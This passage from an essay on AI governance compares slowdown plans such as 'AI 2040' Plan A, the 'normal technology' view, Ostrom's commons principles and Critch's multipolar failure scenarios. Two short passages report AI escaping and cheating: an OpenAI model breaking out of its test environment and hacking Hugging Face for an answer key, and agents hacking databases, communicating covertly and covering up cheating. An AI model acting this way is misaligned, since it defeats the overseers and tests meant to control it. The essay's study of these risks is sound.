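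Supporters of chip controls reply that enforcement would mean monitoring buildings rather than people. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander compared the critics to technologists who used to tell a Washington official that only a world dictatorship could enforce an ordinary-sounding regulation. This reply holds as long as dangerous AI needs large data centres. A ban on research is harder to defend this way. Researchers carry ideas in their heads, so enforcing a ban for decades could mean monitoring what scientists write and discuss.

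### "AI 2040: Plan A"

The most detailed plan for a slowdown is a story, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 as a recommendation to American policymakers. Its lead author is Thomas Larsen, and its best-known author is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose team had earlier published *AI 2027*, a forecast in which an AI race ends in catastrophe. In the new story, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Alexander, who helped with the writing, explained that its main assumption is that America makes only good choices, while every other country acts in its own interest and cheats when it benefits from doing so.

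Hamamoto (2026) sets out the scenario's timeline in *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide to it. Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little. By 2028 AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election, and the data centres under construction cost twice as much as the American military budget. In 2029 the new president declares that "this mad race toward superintelligence must end" and proposes a deal, which China accepts. China's leaders fear unrest, unemployment, rogue AI and what America might do with superintelligence. Alexander adds that China is losing the race, so it would benefit from an enforced tie.

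The deal begins with rules that are crude but easy to check. All new training stops, but companies may keep running their existing models. The largest chip owners declare their holdings first, and within a year every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing, or about 2,800 high-end chips, must do the same. About 1% of chip sales can't be traced, mostly because of smuggling and scrapped chips. Analysts find half of the missing chips with satellite images, and governments offer money and an amnesty for the rest. By the end of the year each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%.

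Under the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, research restarts in 2030 in two kinds of data centre. Inference centres serve customers and may run only approved models. Kokotajlo told Lawfare's podcast that engineers could limit the connections between chips in inference centres, which would make training extremely inefficient. Research centres train new models, and American and Chinese auditors record nearly everything that happens there. The public can read almost all of it, including the algorithms. The finished models stay secret, and only about one megabyte of data a second may leave a research centre, so stealing a model over the network would take decades.

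From 2030 to 2035 the two governments raise a shared ceiling on what AI may do. They prefer to make models more capable with more computing power rather than better algorithms, because they can switch off a data centre but can't take back a published idea. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, they pause. Companies keep these AIs in guarded buildings, where AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people.

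The authors expect the pause to give time for alignment research that people could not do alone. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said that even a decade probably wouldn't be enough with human researchers alone, but that a few years might be with a billion honest AIs, each working a hundred times as fast as a person. Under the deal, the economy meanwhile grows extraordinarily fast, and governments share out some of the proceeds. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute thought 50% growth in a single year was close to "science fantasy", but the deal doesn't depend on that number.

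The story ends in 2040, when researchers are very confident that the AIs are aligned and governments give the AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Elected leaders and China's government go on making ordinary policy. From then on people cannot shut the AIs down, and the AIs begin a careful advance to superintelligence. Under the plan, the pause would continue if alignment remained unsolved. Institutions would therefore have ten years in which they could correct mistakes, but would then give up that ability, so they would have to be right about the AIs' alignment.

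### If the deal breaks down

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, thinks the plan would make a failed deal more dangerous than no deal. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he points out that under the plan the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by the start of 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while governments restrict what people do with it. He compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. He cites Plan A's own estimate that each tenfold increase in computing makes the final sprint to superintelligence five times as fast. At that rate, a sprint that would have taken a year takes about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Kokotajlo guessed a factor of three on the podcast, which still shortens the year to about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040.

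Plan A's safeguard is mutually assured compute destruction. America builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize or destroy them, and each side holds switches that disable the other's chips. If the deal collapses, both countries lose the computing they have built since it began. Davidson doubts that this would work:

- Inspectors might take days to notice a violation, and by then the sprint could be over.
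- A cheating country could smuggle out its models and defend its data centres before the rival destroyed them.
- The rival might decide not to destroy them, because it would lose its own in return.

He is most concerned about the last. Suppose America cheats. By 2040 China would have 20% of the world's computing and America 35%. If both lost their new data centres, they would fall back on chips stored from before the deal, of which China holds 8% and America 80%. China would go from having more than half as much computing as America to a tenth as much, and both economies would lose the factories and robots that had come to run them. A Chinese leader would accept this only if they feared an AI takeover more than an American victory, and were sure enough to act within days.

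Kokotajlo replied on the Lawfare podcast that the safeguard is desirable but not essential. Without it, he said, frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway, which could start a world war. If the data centres were in Mongolia and Canada, he argued, each side's army could quickly seize the other's, and the owners would wreck their own machines before letting an enemy have them. This is a good answer to the fear that destroying data centres would mean war, but it doesn't settle whether a leader would make the first move, since China can't seize the American sites without expecting to lose its own. Friedman warns in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a false alarm could set off the destruction, because each side would have to act first or lose its chance. He also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient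 locations, although their citizens would have a say.

Davidson would rather do the opposite of Plan A: stop building data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. This has two drawbacks. Software is more likely to leak to secret projects, and larger models that reason in readable words are probably easier to check than small, efficient ones. But governments could later allow more data centres if that seemed safer, while it would be very hard to destroy data centres that half the economy relied on. Davidson still calls the basic logic of Plan A sound.

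Both Plan A and Davidson's variant depend on a judgement about how long a deal can last. Plan A predicts that a complete shutdown, which it calls Plan S, would collapse within about a decade and produce little alignment research, because researchers would have no new models to study. MIRI's treaty is close to Plan S. Soares, in comments that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) collected in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, called Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen, but expected people working with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thought the honest answer would probably be to back off, and that people would be unlikely to listen. He thus expects governments to keep a simple ban for longer than Plan A predicts, but has less confidence than Plan A that they would heed bad news in the middle of a project.

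### Who would hold the power

Many critics of Plan A worry about the governments running it. Under the plan, approved models would refuse some requests, companies would keep records of AI work in dangerous fields, and only models behind the frontier could offer complete privacy. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also notes that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes between nations.

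In one reply, a defender of Plan A accepts that America and China could begin with it and move to a more authoritarian version, but argues that the same is true of every other plan, and that Plan A at least puts advanced AI in the hands of more companies in more countries and lets the public see what they do. Open research also helps regulators who don't understand a model themselves, because rival firms and academics can check published work. When only a company's staff know how the model works, officials have to rely on people with a stake in the decision.

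The authors guess that this openness would let about 67% of new algorithmic knowledge leak to secret projects, against 14% if the researchers were locked inside the data centres. They accept the leaks because they fear poor regulation more than secret projects, and their biggest worry is bad decisions by governments and companies during Plan A. In their view, therefore, a signed and verified treaty would leave much of the problem of self-governance unsolved.

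Davidson warns that Plan A would give China a better chance of winning the AI race if the deal failed, because the plan lets China nearly catch up in computing and its openness gives China America's algorithms. He thinks a Chinese victory would probably leave one dictator ruling the world, but he judges that the plan reduces the risk of AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship. An American official who expects AI to be easy to control would weigh the two risks differently and refuse the deal.

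### Whether leaders would agree

The authors don't expect their advice to prevail. Hamamoto reports their estimates for each path America could take in 2029. The takeover risks are median guesses by Eli Lifland, one of the authors, who said he was not confident in the exact figures. The last column gives the range of odds from five authors.

| Plan | What America does | Takeover risk | Odds of happening |
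|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 28% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI and spends the lead on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies by regulation | 55% | 8–25% |
| C | Lets the leading company spend some of its lead on safety | 60% | 10–20% |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | 75% | 25–50% |

Given these numbers, a plan that will probably not happen can still be worth working on. If campaigners moved one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A, they would cut the overall risk of takeover by about half a point, which is a lot when everyone's lives are at stake. The gain depends on the gap between 28% and 75%, though, and people who think AI is easier to control would put the two much closer together. Kokotajlo himself described Plan A as "playing Russian roulette with everyone", with a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe.

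In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key. Afterwards he raised his odds for Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut those for Plan D from 30% to 20%. He was also encouraged by a letter in which more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The change in his estimates is small, and he helped write the plan, but the change fits the idea that a warning shot can increase political will.

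A deal can't depend on one brave president, because it has to survive elections and changes of mood on both sides for over a decade. In the interview, as summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo compared Plan A to the alliance between America and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two countries distrusted and spied on each other, yet their officials planned the war together every day. He expects Plan A to look more like that than like a treaty that both sides sign and then leave alone. However, the wartime allies had an obvious shared enemy, and their alliance fell apart once that enemy was beaten. An AI deal would have to be held together by a shared belief in the danger of AI, and many politicians still don't believe in it.

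In the story, almost nothing important happens until China agrees, but in August 2026 its authors wrote that it might be better to regulate American companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models, so slowing America would partly slow China too. The authors suggested several rules, such as a temporary pause on more capable models, or a requirement that companies use about 70% of their computing to serve customers and 25% for safety research that outsiders can inspect. On 30 September Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that leading companies use around half their computing for AI research, and that cutting this to about 10% would slow the race considerably.

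Starting with domestic regulation requires only one government to act, and it would give that government some practice at enforcement before it had to inspect a rival. By Lifland's estimates, though, most of the danger would remain unless other countries joined, since the risk of takeover under domestic regulation alone is still 55%.

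## The view that institutions will adapt as they have before

MIRI's treaty and Plan A both require governments to get one very large decision right before superintelligence arrives. Other researchers doubt that any single decision will matter so much. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, while courts, regulators, engineers and voters deal with its dangers one at a time. Shulman's argument for hope depends on a few leaders noticing the danger and choosing well. This view relies less on leaders, because thousands of ordinary organisations would each handle part of the problem and correct their own mistakes.

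The best-known defence of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that people can and should keep control of AI as a tool, and that doing so takes neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. The word doesn't imply that AI is trivial, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

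### Why slow spread would give institutions time

Narayanan and Kapoor separate several steps that AI forecasts often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build products with it, people start using the products, and eventually firms, professions and laws change to fit them. The last step is usually slow. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people.

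AI progress is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, and losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers could put more cars on the road only as the cars became safer.

A capability is therefore different from its use. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests recalling and applying knowledge, which language models are good at. So the score is a poor guide to whether GPT-4 could practise law. Even a useful ability can go unused. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reported that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any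 given day.

They treat the fear of losing control in the same way. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but argue that a capable system also needs power to do great harm, and that people decide how much power it gets. A company can limit an AI to the files it needs for a task, audit it, make its actions reversible and install automatic cut-offs. Firms also have a commercial reason to try a system on small jobs before they trust it with big ones. Their argument assumes that an AI acting alone won't be far more capable than people working with AI, an assumption that Yudkowsky and MIRI reject.

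### How earlier safety races ended

American steamboat companies, mines, meatpackers and clothing factories all went through periods when competitors cut corners on safety. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that the companies could do this because workers and customers bore much of the losses from accidents and found it hard to judge the danger beforehand. Inspections, liability and labelling shifted those losses back to the companies, and the races stopped. In the race between two developers described earlier, this amounts to raising D, each developer's own loss from a disaster, until it is in each developer's interest to be careful.

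Narayanan and Kapoor also think the self-driving car industry has rewarded caution. Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo, and Uber had to sell off its self-driving unit. Social media went worse. Its recommendation systems may have harmed many people, but the link is hard to prove, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble self-driving cars and others to resemble social media.

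Liability can raise D only so far, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the bankruptcy of a careless giant company would be little comfort if civilisation collapsed with it. They propose stopping any company from becoming that dominant.

They expect less racing between countries, because accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them. They compare AI to nuclear power, which never had an arms race, rather than nuclear weapons. But they leave military AI out of the analysis, and military rivalry is one of the main reasons governments might refuse a slowdown.

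### Resilience instead of one grand solution

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. One example is defending against phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a criminal, so training a model to refuse will either block honest users or miss the criminals. Spam filters, safer browsers and staff training protect people no matter who wrote the email. Companies that supply materials for synthetic biology can also screen their orders for anything dangerous, whether or not the customer used AI.

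They contrast this with nonproliferation, which keeps powerful AI in few hands through chip controls, licences or bans on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. They argue that as training gets cheaper, governments would need ever harsher measures to enforce these limits, and a country that relied on the limits would have little other protection when they failed. MIRI's treaty is a strict form of nonproliferation.

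Each approach can do harm if the other side is right about AI. Open models help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but if it isn't, they could put an uncontrollable system within everyone's reach. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measures that help in both cases, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical staff in government. They would also cautiously promote open models and competition, and be ready to change course.

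*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) uses the history of computer security as its main evidence that resilience works. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing software automatically and fixing it faster, and nobody restricted access to computers. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) expect AI hacking to lead to a similar outcome, in which companies continuously check and repair their software. But this may take a few years of constant hacks, which could hurt many people even if adaptation succeeds.

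### A job that never ends

In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025), Stephen Casper makes a related case to people who worry about extreme risks. He objects to the idea that humanity will either pass or fail at one critical moment. He argues that if people survive powerful AI, either one coalition will monopolise it or it will spread, and he thinks it will spread, as other transformative technologies have. Nuclear weapons could have given one country a form of control over the world in the 1940s, but no country achieved it.

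Once many people have powerful AI, some of them will be reckless or malicious, and solving alignment would only make their AIs serve them better. Casper again compares AI to nuclear technology. Engineers have almost completely solved the problem of making that technology do what its users want, since reactors reliably make electricity and bombs reliably destroy cities, but the world is still in danger from nuclear war for institutional reasons. He would therefore put government capacity, transparency and disaster preparation ahead of more alignment research.

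A reader who works on alignment agreed that institutions matter but thought Casper had set up a false choice. The reader pointed out that some scientists study dangerous viruses without the strictest precautions, and that inventing those precautions was still worthwhile. Casper replied that he wasn't against alignment solutions, but he thought it more likely than not that people were already good enough at alignment for safety. The reader strongly disagreed, expecting future AI to be much harder to align. Another reader accepted that there would be institutional problems but didn't think they would be endless. This reader argued that within a few decades, systems much smarter than people would change how people coordinate and make today's difficulties obsolete.

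Casper doubts that a small group could take over the world, because power is embedded in structures that are hard to overthrow. They are hard to overthrow partly because institutions are weak when they act against interests their members share. A company can get its staff to work late, but if it asked them to endanger their own children, many would refuse, leak or leave. Extinction is against everyone's interests, so an institution heading towards it should meet resistance from inside. The letter from more than 1,000 employees of AI companies is consistent with this. But members have to see the danger first, and in a race each of them may think that quitting just helps a less careful rival. A company that replaces most of its staff with AI also has fewer people who can refuse.

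### Ostrom's eight principles

The adaptive view has support from theory as well as history. Many economists once expected people who shared a pasture or a river to ruin it unless the state took charge or somebody divided it into private property. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom described groups that had sustained a shared resource for centuries without either. Near Valencia in Spain, for example, 84 farmers who used the same two canals met in 1435 to approve rules about who could have water, how to share it in bad years and what fines to impose. Their successors still govern the canals. Ostrom identified eight principles that these lasting arrangements had in common, but she did not claim that they were a recipe.

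Applying them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, requires identifying what the developers share. The closest equivalent to the river is a margin of safety, which each developer uses up by moving faster.

| Principle | Valencia's farmers | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows who may use the resource | Only certain plots have a right to canal water | Holds loosely, and weakening |
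| Rules fit local conditions | Different rules apply in wet years, dry seasons and droughts | Holds in some industries |
| People under the rules help to change them | Farmers on each canal choose its officials and rules | Holds for companies, barely for the public |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | Farmers watch each other, and their officials employ guards | Could hold |
| Penalties start small and rise | Fines depend on how serious the offence is | Fails, but could partly hold |
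| Disputes are quick and cheap to settle | A water court meets every Thursday, without lawyers | Fails between countries |
| Outside authorities let users organise | Spain's rulers left the farmers to run the canals | Unsettled |
| Small groups fit inside larger ones | The heads of the canals decide together when drought rules begin | Could hold, but has no top level |

Membership looks clear for now because few companies can afford to train a leading model, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this won't last, since open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A more serious mismatch is that most of the people an AI disaster would hurt don't develop AI and have little say in the rules, whereas Valencia's farmers both used the water and suffered when it ran out. Regulators of cars, aircraft and medical devices have rules that fit their industries and can apply them to products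 that contain AI. Rules for developing general-purpose models are much newer, and the models change quickly.

Monitoring takes little effort in Valencia because farmers take water in turn. The next farmer is waiting at the ditch and will notice if the one before takes too long. Plan A's auditors would be in a similar position. The United States is far from having such a system. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026), the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that nobody knew which agency would judge whether companies had kept their safety commitments, or what would count as breaking them.

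Cato found the same vagueness about penalties. The government had put export controls on one leading AI company with little explanation, and an official had said it would probably do the same to companies that did not cooperate. Congress could fix much of this by naming a regulator, defining offences and setting a scale of fines, but it would be harder to guarantee that a first offence was minor. A farmer who steals an hour of water doesn't empty the river, so his neighbours can fine him lightly and expect him to behave better. If one forbidden training run could cause a catastrophe, the penalty has to deter the first attempt.

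American courts can settle some disputes about AI. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argues in *Slippery slop* (2026) that product liability, negligence and consumer protection laws already cover AI companies, and several judges have let such lawsuits proceed past the initial stage. But lawsuits are slow, and rival countries have no court that they would all obey.

People disagree about whether AI companies should be free to organise themselves. Competition law can stop rivals from agreeing to hold back a product, and Khan reports that Amodei has proposed an exemption that would let companies slow down together. She opposes it, comparing it to Meta's attempts to oversee itself from around 2018, which she thinks were meant mainly to keep regulators away. Ostrom's research doesn't settle the argument in the companies' favour, because the farmers she studied had to live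 with the results of their own rules, while AI companies can leave much of the damage to others.

### Governance by many overlapping centres

Several levels of government already regulate AI. American state legislators introduced about 700 bills on AI in 2024 and passed dozens, while federal agencies, foreign governments and the European Union make rules of their own. Ostrom called this kind of arrangement polycentric, meaning that it has many overlapping centres of decision, each with some authority of its own. Different places can try different rules and copy what works, and if one regulator fails, another may catch the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend polycentric governance for AI, including competition among regulators.

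How well adaptation works depends on the kind of harm. If fifty regulators each prevent some AI-assisted fraud, each one's success reduces the total, and one lax regulator does limited damage. But if a single developer could cause a worldwide catastrophe, everyone's safety depends on the rules where the most reckless developer works. Bostrom's case for an authority above states applies to this second kind of harm.

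### Communities that could survive their mistakes

The most serious objection to applying Ostrom's work to AI is that the communities she studied had time and could recover from their mistakes. Each group in her book lived within one country and had no more than about 15,000 members. The populations with the most durable arrangements had stayed stable for generations and expected to share a future. If they set a bad rule, they lost part of a harvest and changed the rule. AI developers work with a technology that changes within months, and the worst mistake might leave nobody able to correct it.

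Tony Rost raises another difficulty in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026). Theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Rost considered a superintelligence with limited authority over people, and found that safeguards that normally work separately begin to fail together, because they all depend on people's ability to understand and oversee the superintelligence. Inspectors of a very capable AI would have a similar problem, whereas any farmer in Valencia could see how much water was in a ditch.

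Defenders of adaptation can reply that rules for AI don't have to be right the first time. Valencia's farmers agreed in advance on different rules for normal and drought years, and governments could write rules that tighten when tests show that an AI has a dangerous new ability. They can also combine liability, audits, incident reports and limits on an AI's access, since each can catch some of what the others miss. *Radical Optionality* recommends that governments act now to build the capacity to govern powerful AI, because nobody yet knows what it will be able to do.

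This reply works well for hacks, fraud, bad medical advice and most of the harms that AI has done so far, because institutions survive them and can learn from them. It is weaker for a loss of control. Several layers of protection make such a disaster less likely, but they would not be independent if an AI could deceive the people who run all of them. Revising rules also takes time, which Ostrom's communities had and AI regulators may not. Someone who trusts institutions to learn therefore has a reason to support a slowdown if AI starts to change faster than institutions can adapt.

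### What the authors concede after 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities advance quickly, so impressive new models would not refute their view. In September 2025 they told readers who had found GPT-5 disappointing that this was no reason to agree with them, and that a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to disagree. In a footnote, they did name one development that would make them more likely to be wrong, which is recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. They said in the main text that such self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence.

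By July 2026 the exception was part of the main argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan said that the framework was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurred, for example through recursive self-improvement, and that people should take that possibility seriously. He still held that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In August he and Kapoor published evidence from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, according to *At a glance*, their list of essays. Their expectation that institutions will have time to adapt now explicitly depends on that limitation, which could change.

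In a May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI was normal. Thompson accepted their account of jobs but thought that AI's unforeseen abilities justified extraordinary restrictions on companies. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that nonproliferation could gain only a few months. But they agreed that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adapt, so slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse. They also said that schools, hospitals and power grids were at real risk, that limiting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

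The Hugging Face break-in in July is harder to fit into their account. They had written that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed, but this harm came from a test. The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two sceptics of AI catastrophe, describes agents that communicated covertly, violated their instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up their cheating. The sceptics saw little evidence that the agents had a will of their own, and thought that new risks usually resemble old ones and have readily available remedies. Better isolation of tests is one such remedy, but regulators who look only at how people use AI would have missed this case.

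Resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, and agencies to work together, share warnings and help hospitals and small towns defend themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the American federal government isn't known for doing these things well, and this is their most important concession for self-governance. They wrote that it had taken no concrete action even on measures both camps support, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They suspect that emergency restrictions appeal to people partly because a president can impose them alone. Resilience, their own remedy, needs many more officials to cooperate, in a government they describe as sclerotic.

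## The view that institutions need new technical tools to govern AI

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly propose that officials do more of what they already know how to do. Critch thinks officials sometimes hold back from regulating because nobody has shown them a rule that companies could follow. Computer scientists can help by working out how to satisfy a rule before anyone passes it. Like the pessimists, Critch worries that competition will push people into outcomes nobody wants, but he thinks researchers can build some of the tools that institutions lack.

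### How research makes a rule possible

Critch uses the term "governance demand" for social and political pressure to make a technology produce or avoid some effect on society, such as pressure for AI to be fair or not to cause human extinction. These demands concern everyone, unlike consumers' demand for products that work well for them.

Researchers can anticipate such a demand by guessing what people will want from AI in 10 to 30 years and starting on the technical problems now. Publishing even a partial solution helps to legitimise the demand, so people begin to expect it to become a law or professional standard. Lawmakers are reluctant to require something that looks impossible. If the necessary methods are ten years away, companies can tell them, sincerely or not, that nobody could comply. That claim is harder to make when the methods are a year away or already exist. A company that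 then fulfils the demand shows that its competitors could do the same. Critch warns researchers never to exaggerate how complete their solutions are.

One example in his post is the secrecy of AI laboratories, which Critch contrasts with the rules for drug companies. Most companies may not make synthetic viruses, and those with a licence have to follow standard safety procedures, with outside auditors checking that they do. In 2020 no comparable rules covered a company that built a dangerous AI system and kept it in its own laboratory, and Critch expected the public to stop accepting this. The European Union's data protection law had already established that governments would regulate what technology companies do with data. But AlphaZero had learned chess without any human data, so a law about data would miss some dangerous systems. Governments would eventually have to hold companies accountable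 for their private use of computing too.

Researchers can prepare for that demand by developing ways to trace a harm to whoever is responsible, and by making the reasoning of AI systems easier for people to understand, which is the aim of interpretability research. If these methods work, lawmakers can require audits of laboratories, and companies can pass them. Critch thought interpretability might be most useful between countries, because rivals that can understand each other's AI systems will find it easier to cooperate. The inspections in MIRI's treaty and in Plan A would meet the kind of demand he predicted.

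Daniel Filan, an AI researcher, objected that some governance demands don't deserve help, because established companies can bend regulation to keep out competitors and people who know little about an activity may regulate it badly. Critch agreed that researchers should serve only legitimate demands, but he still valued the European law for starting the process. In Critch's favour, Filan thought that giving more people a say over AI companies would probably reduce the risk of extinction, since almost everybody wants humanity to survive and outsiders may be less biased about how dangerous a company's technology is.

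Critch claims only that a working solution makes a demand harder to dismiss. Institutions won't necessarily adopt a rule just because someone has shown it is feasible, as the slow response to gain-of-function research makes clear.

### Why Critch expects people to need algorithms that govern algorithms

Critch's main reason for wanting new tools is a forecast of what happens if alignment goes well. It has five steps:

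1. Once companies can build very powerful AI that does what its user wants, they will sell it. Sales bring in money and information, and the public and politicians would resent a company that kept such AI to itself.
2. This AI therefore spreads widely, in what Critch calls the "alignment revolution".
3. Unless people work very hard to keep society simple enough to understand, it becomes far more complicated. They then struggle to follow important events, or to hold the world economy accountable for human welfare.
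4. Because events move too fast for people to monitor, they need algorithms to hold other algorithms accountable. An "algorithmic society" would need an "algorithmic government".
5. Today's laws are much better than the replacements that many computer scientists naively propose. Critch therefore hopes that money and influence will slowly move to the parts of computer science that best understand how hard it is to write a society's values into code.

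Critch admits that he may be wrong about AI spreading widely, and Plan A's pause would keep the most capable systems from spreading. Narayanan and Kapoor would doubt that society will change so fast. People could also agree, as an alternative to the fourth step, to use the new AI more slowly until the law catches up. Critch considered this and wrote that he did not believe existing legal norms were developed enough to manage such an economy. Much of his forecast depends on that judgement, but he gives no evidence for it in the post.

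He does give a calculation that shows how much safer each operation must be as AI systems multiply. Suppose people and AI systems carry out a million important operations, such as handing a task to an AI or letting one AI upgrade another, and any of them might cause a catastrophe. To be even 55% sure that none does, people need each operation to be about 99.99994% safe, because 0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times is about 0.55. If each were 99.99% safe, a catastrophe would be practically certain. The calculation assumes that people learn nothing from near misses, but they would change their methods after one, though that helps only if some failures are small enough to survive.

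Critch had worked out much of this with David Krueger, another AI researcher. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes 29 research directions, beginning with one person who delegates a task to one AI system and ending with many people who delegate to many systems. Twelve directions belong to the first case and only four to the last. For each direction, Critch and Krueger ask how the research could backfire. Work on cooperation between AI systems, for instance, might stop them from fighting, but Critch warned that it might also help them cooperate in ways that exclude people.

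Critch and Krueger also introduced the term prepotent AI for, roughly, AI that would transform the whole world and be impossible or very difficult for people to turn off, even if they worked together. Such an AI need not match humans in every ability. Under this definition, the strength of institutions helps determine which systems are dangerous, because governments that distrust one another might be unable to stop a system that closely cooperating governments could turn off.

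### Turning many preferences into one decision

Critch considered computational social choice, which uses algorithms to reach group decisions from individual preferences, the most mature field for this purpose. Participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money, shows how much the choice of algorithm matters. Suppose a town has 100 residents, a budget of $100,000 and projects that cost $10,000 each. The 60 people in the north all vote for the same ten northern projects, and the 40 in the south all vote for the same ten southern ones. If the town funds the projects with the most votes, the north gets all ten of its projects and the south gets none. If the algorithm instead gives each resident $1,000 to put towards projects they voted for, the north gets six and the south gets four.

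Aarau in Switzerland and several Polish cities have adopted fairer voting methods. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to a handbook, reports that these methods produced more winning projects and represented more of the voters. One of the handbook's chapters covers ways AI could help, such as working out people's preferences from incomplete information, helping them choose someone to vote on their behalf, or designing the voting rules.

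Some disagreements have no obvious solution. Suppose three countries are choosing between a ban on a dangerous kind of AI, a licensing system and no rule at all. The first prefers the ban, then licences. The second prefers licences, then no rule. The third prefers no rule, then the ban, because it thinks licences would protect its rivals' companies. Two countries prefer a ban to licences, two prefer licences to no rule, and two prefer no rule to a ban. Whatever they choose, a majority would rather have something else. If they vote on two options at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

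Whoever designs the algorithm for a group decision has a similar power, which is why Critch thinks that leaving these questions for future AI to solve is "a terrible idea". A future AI might design a better voting rule than any person could, but its users would still have to decide whether to trust it, and they would be poorly placed to judge whether the rule was reasonable if they had not studied the questions themselves. Critch also rated the field highly when he scored research areas by how much they would help humanity survive.

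### A catastrophe without a rebellion

In 2020 Critch argued that alignment was not enough, but he did not describe how a world of obedient AI systems might end in disaster. He did so in March 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A multipolar failure is a catastrophe in a world with many powerful AI systems or groups, none of which is mainly responsible.

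His main story begins with companies that buy AI software to advise their managers. The software does so well that it replaces most of the managers, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another, hire robots to build things and eventually need nothing from the rest of the economy. They stop using banks because banks are too slow, so regulators lose the records they would have audited. They also sell excellent goods cheaply, which makes it hard to convince a court that they are harming anyone. By the time people are sure the companies are not serving them, the companies are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The companies slowly use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can't survive.

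Critch then changes the details, but the ending stays the same. In one version, software replaces the engineers first. In another, the banks automate themselves and some countries relax their rules to attract business, so stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. He compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter much who is at the front. He calls such a process robust and agent-agnostic, meaning that it continues even if different people or machines carry out the steps. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch develop the idea, explained that in such cases it makes more sense to study the structure of a market, including its monopolies, regulators and unions, than the choices of particular firms.

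Yudkowsky and Alexander described similar traps, but Critch went on to suggest two responses. Developers could give each AI a strong aversion to harming humanity. Governments and companies could also reduce the pressure to compete and find ways of dealing with one another that reward cooperation. He thought both were valuable and probably necessary. Some competitive processes do good, and he endorsed a proposal for regulators to compete at finding ways to control AI risks, which resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's polycentric governance.

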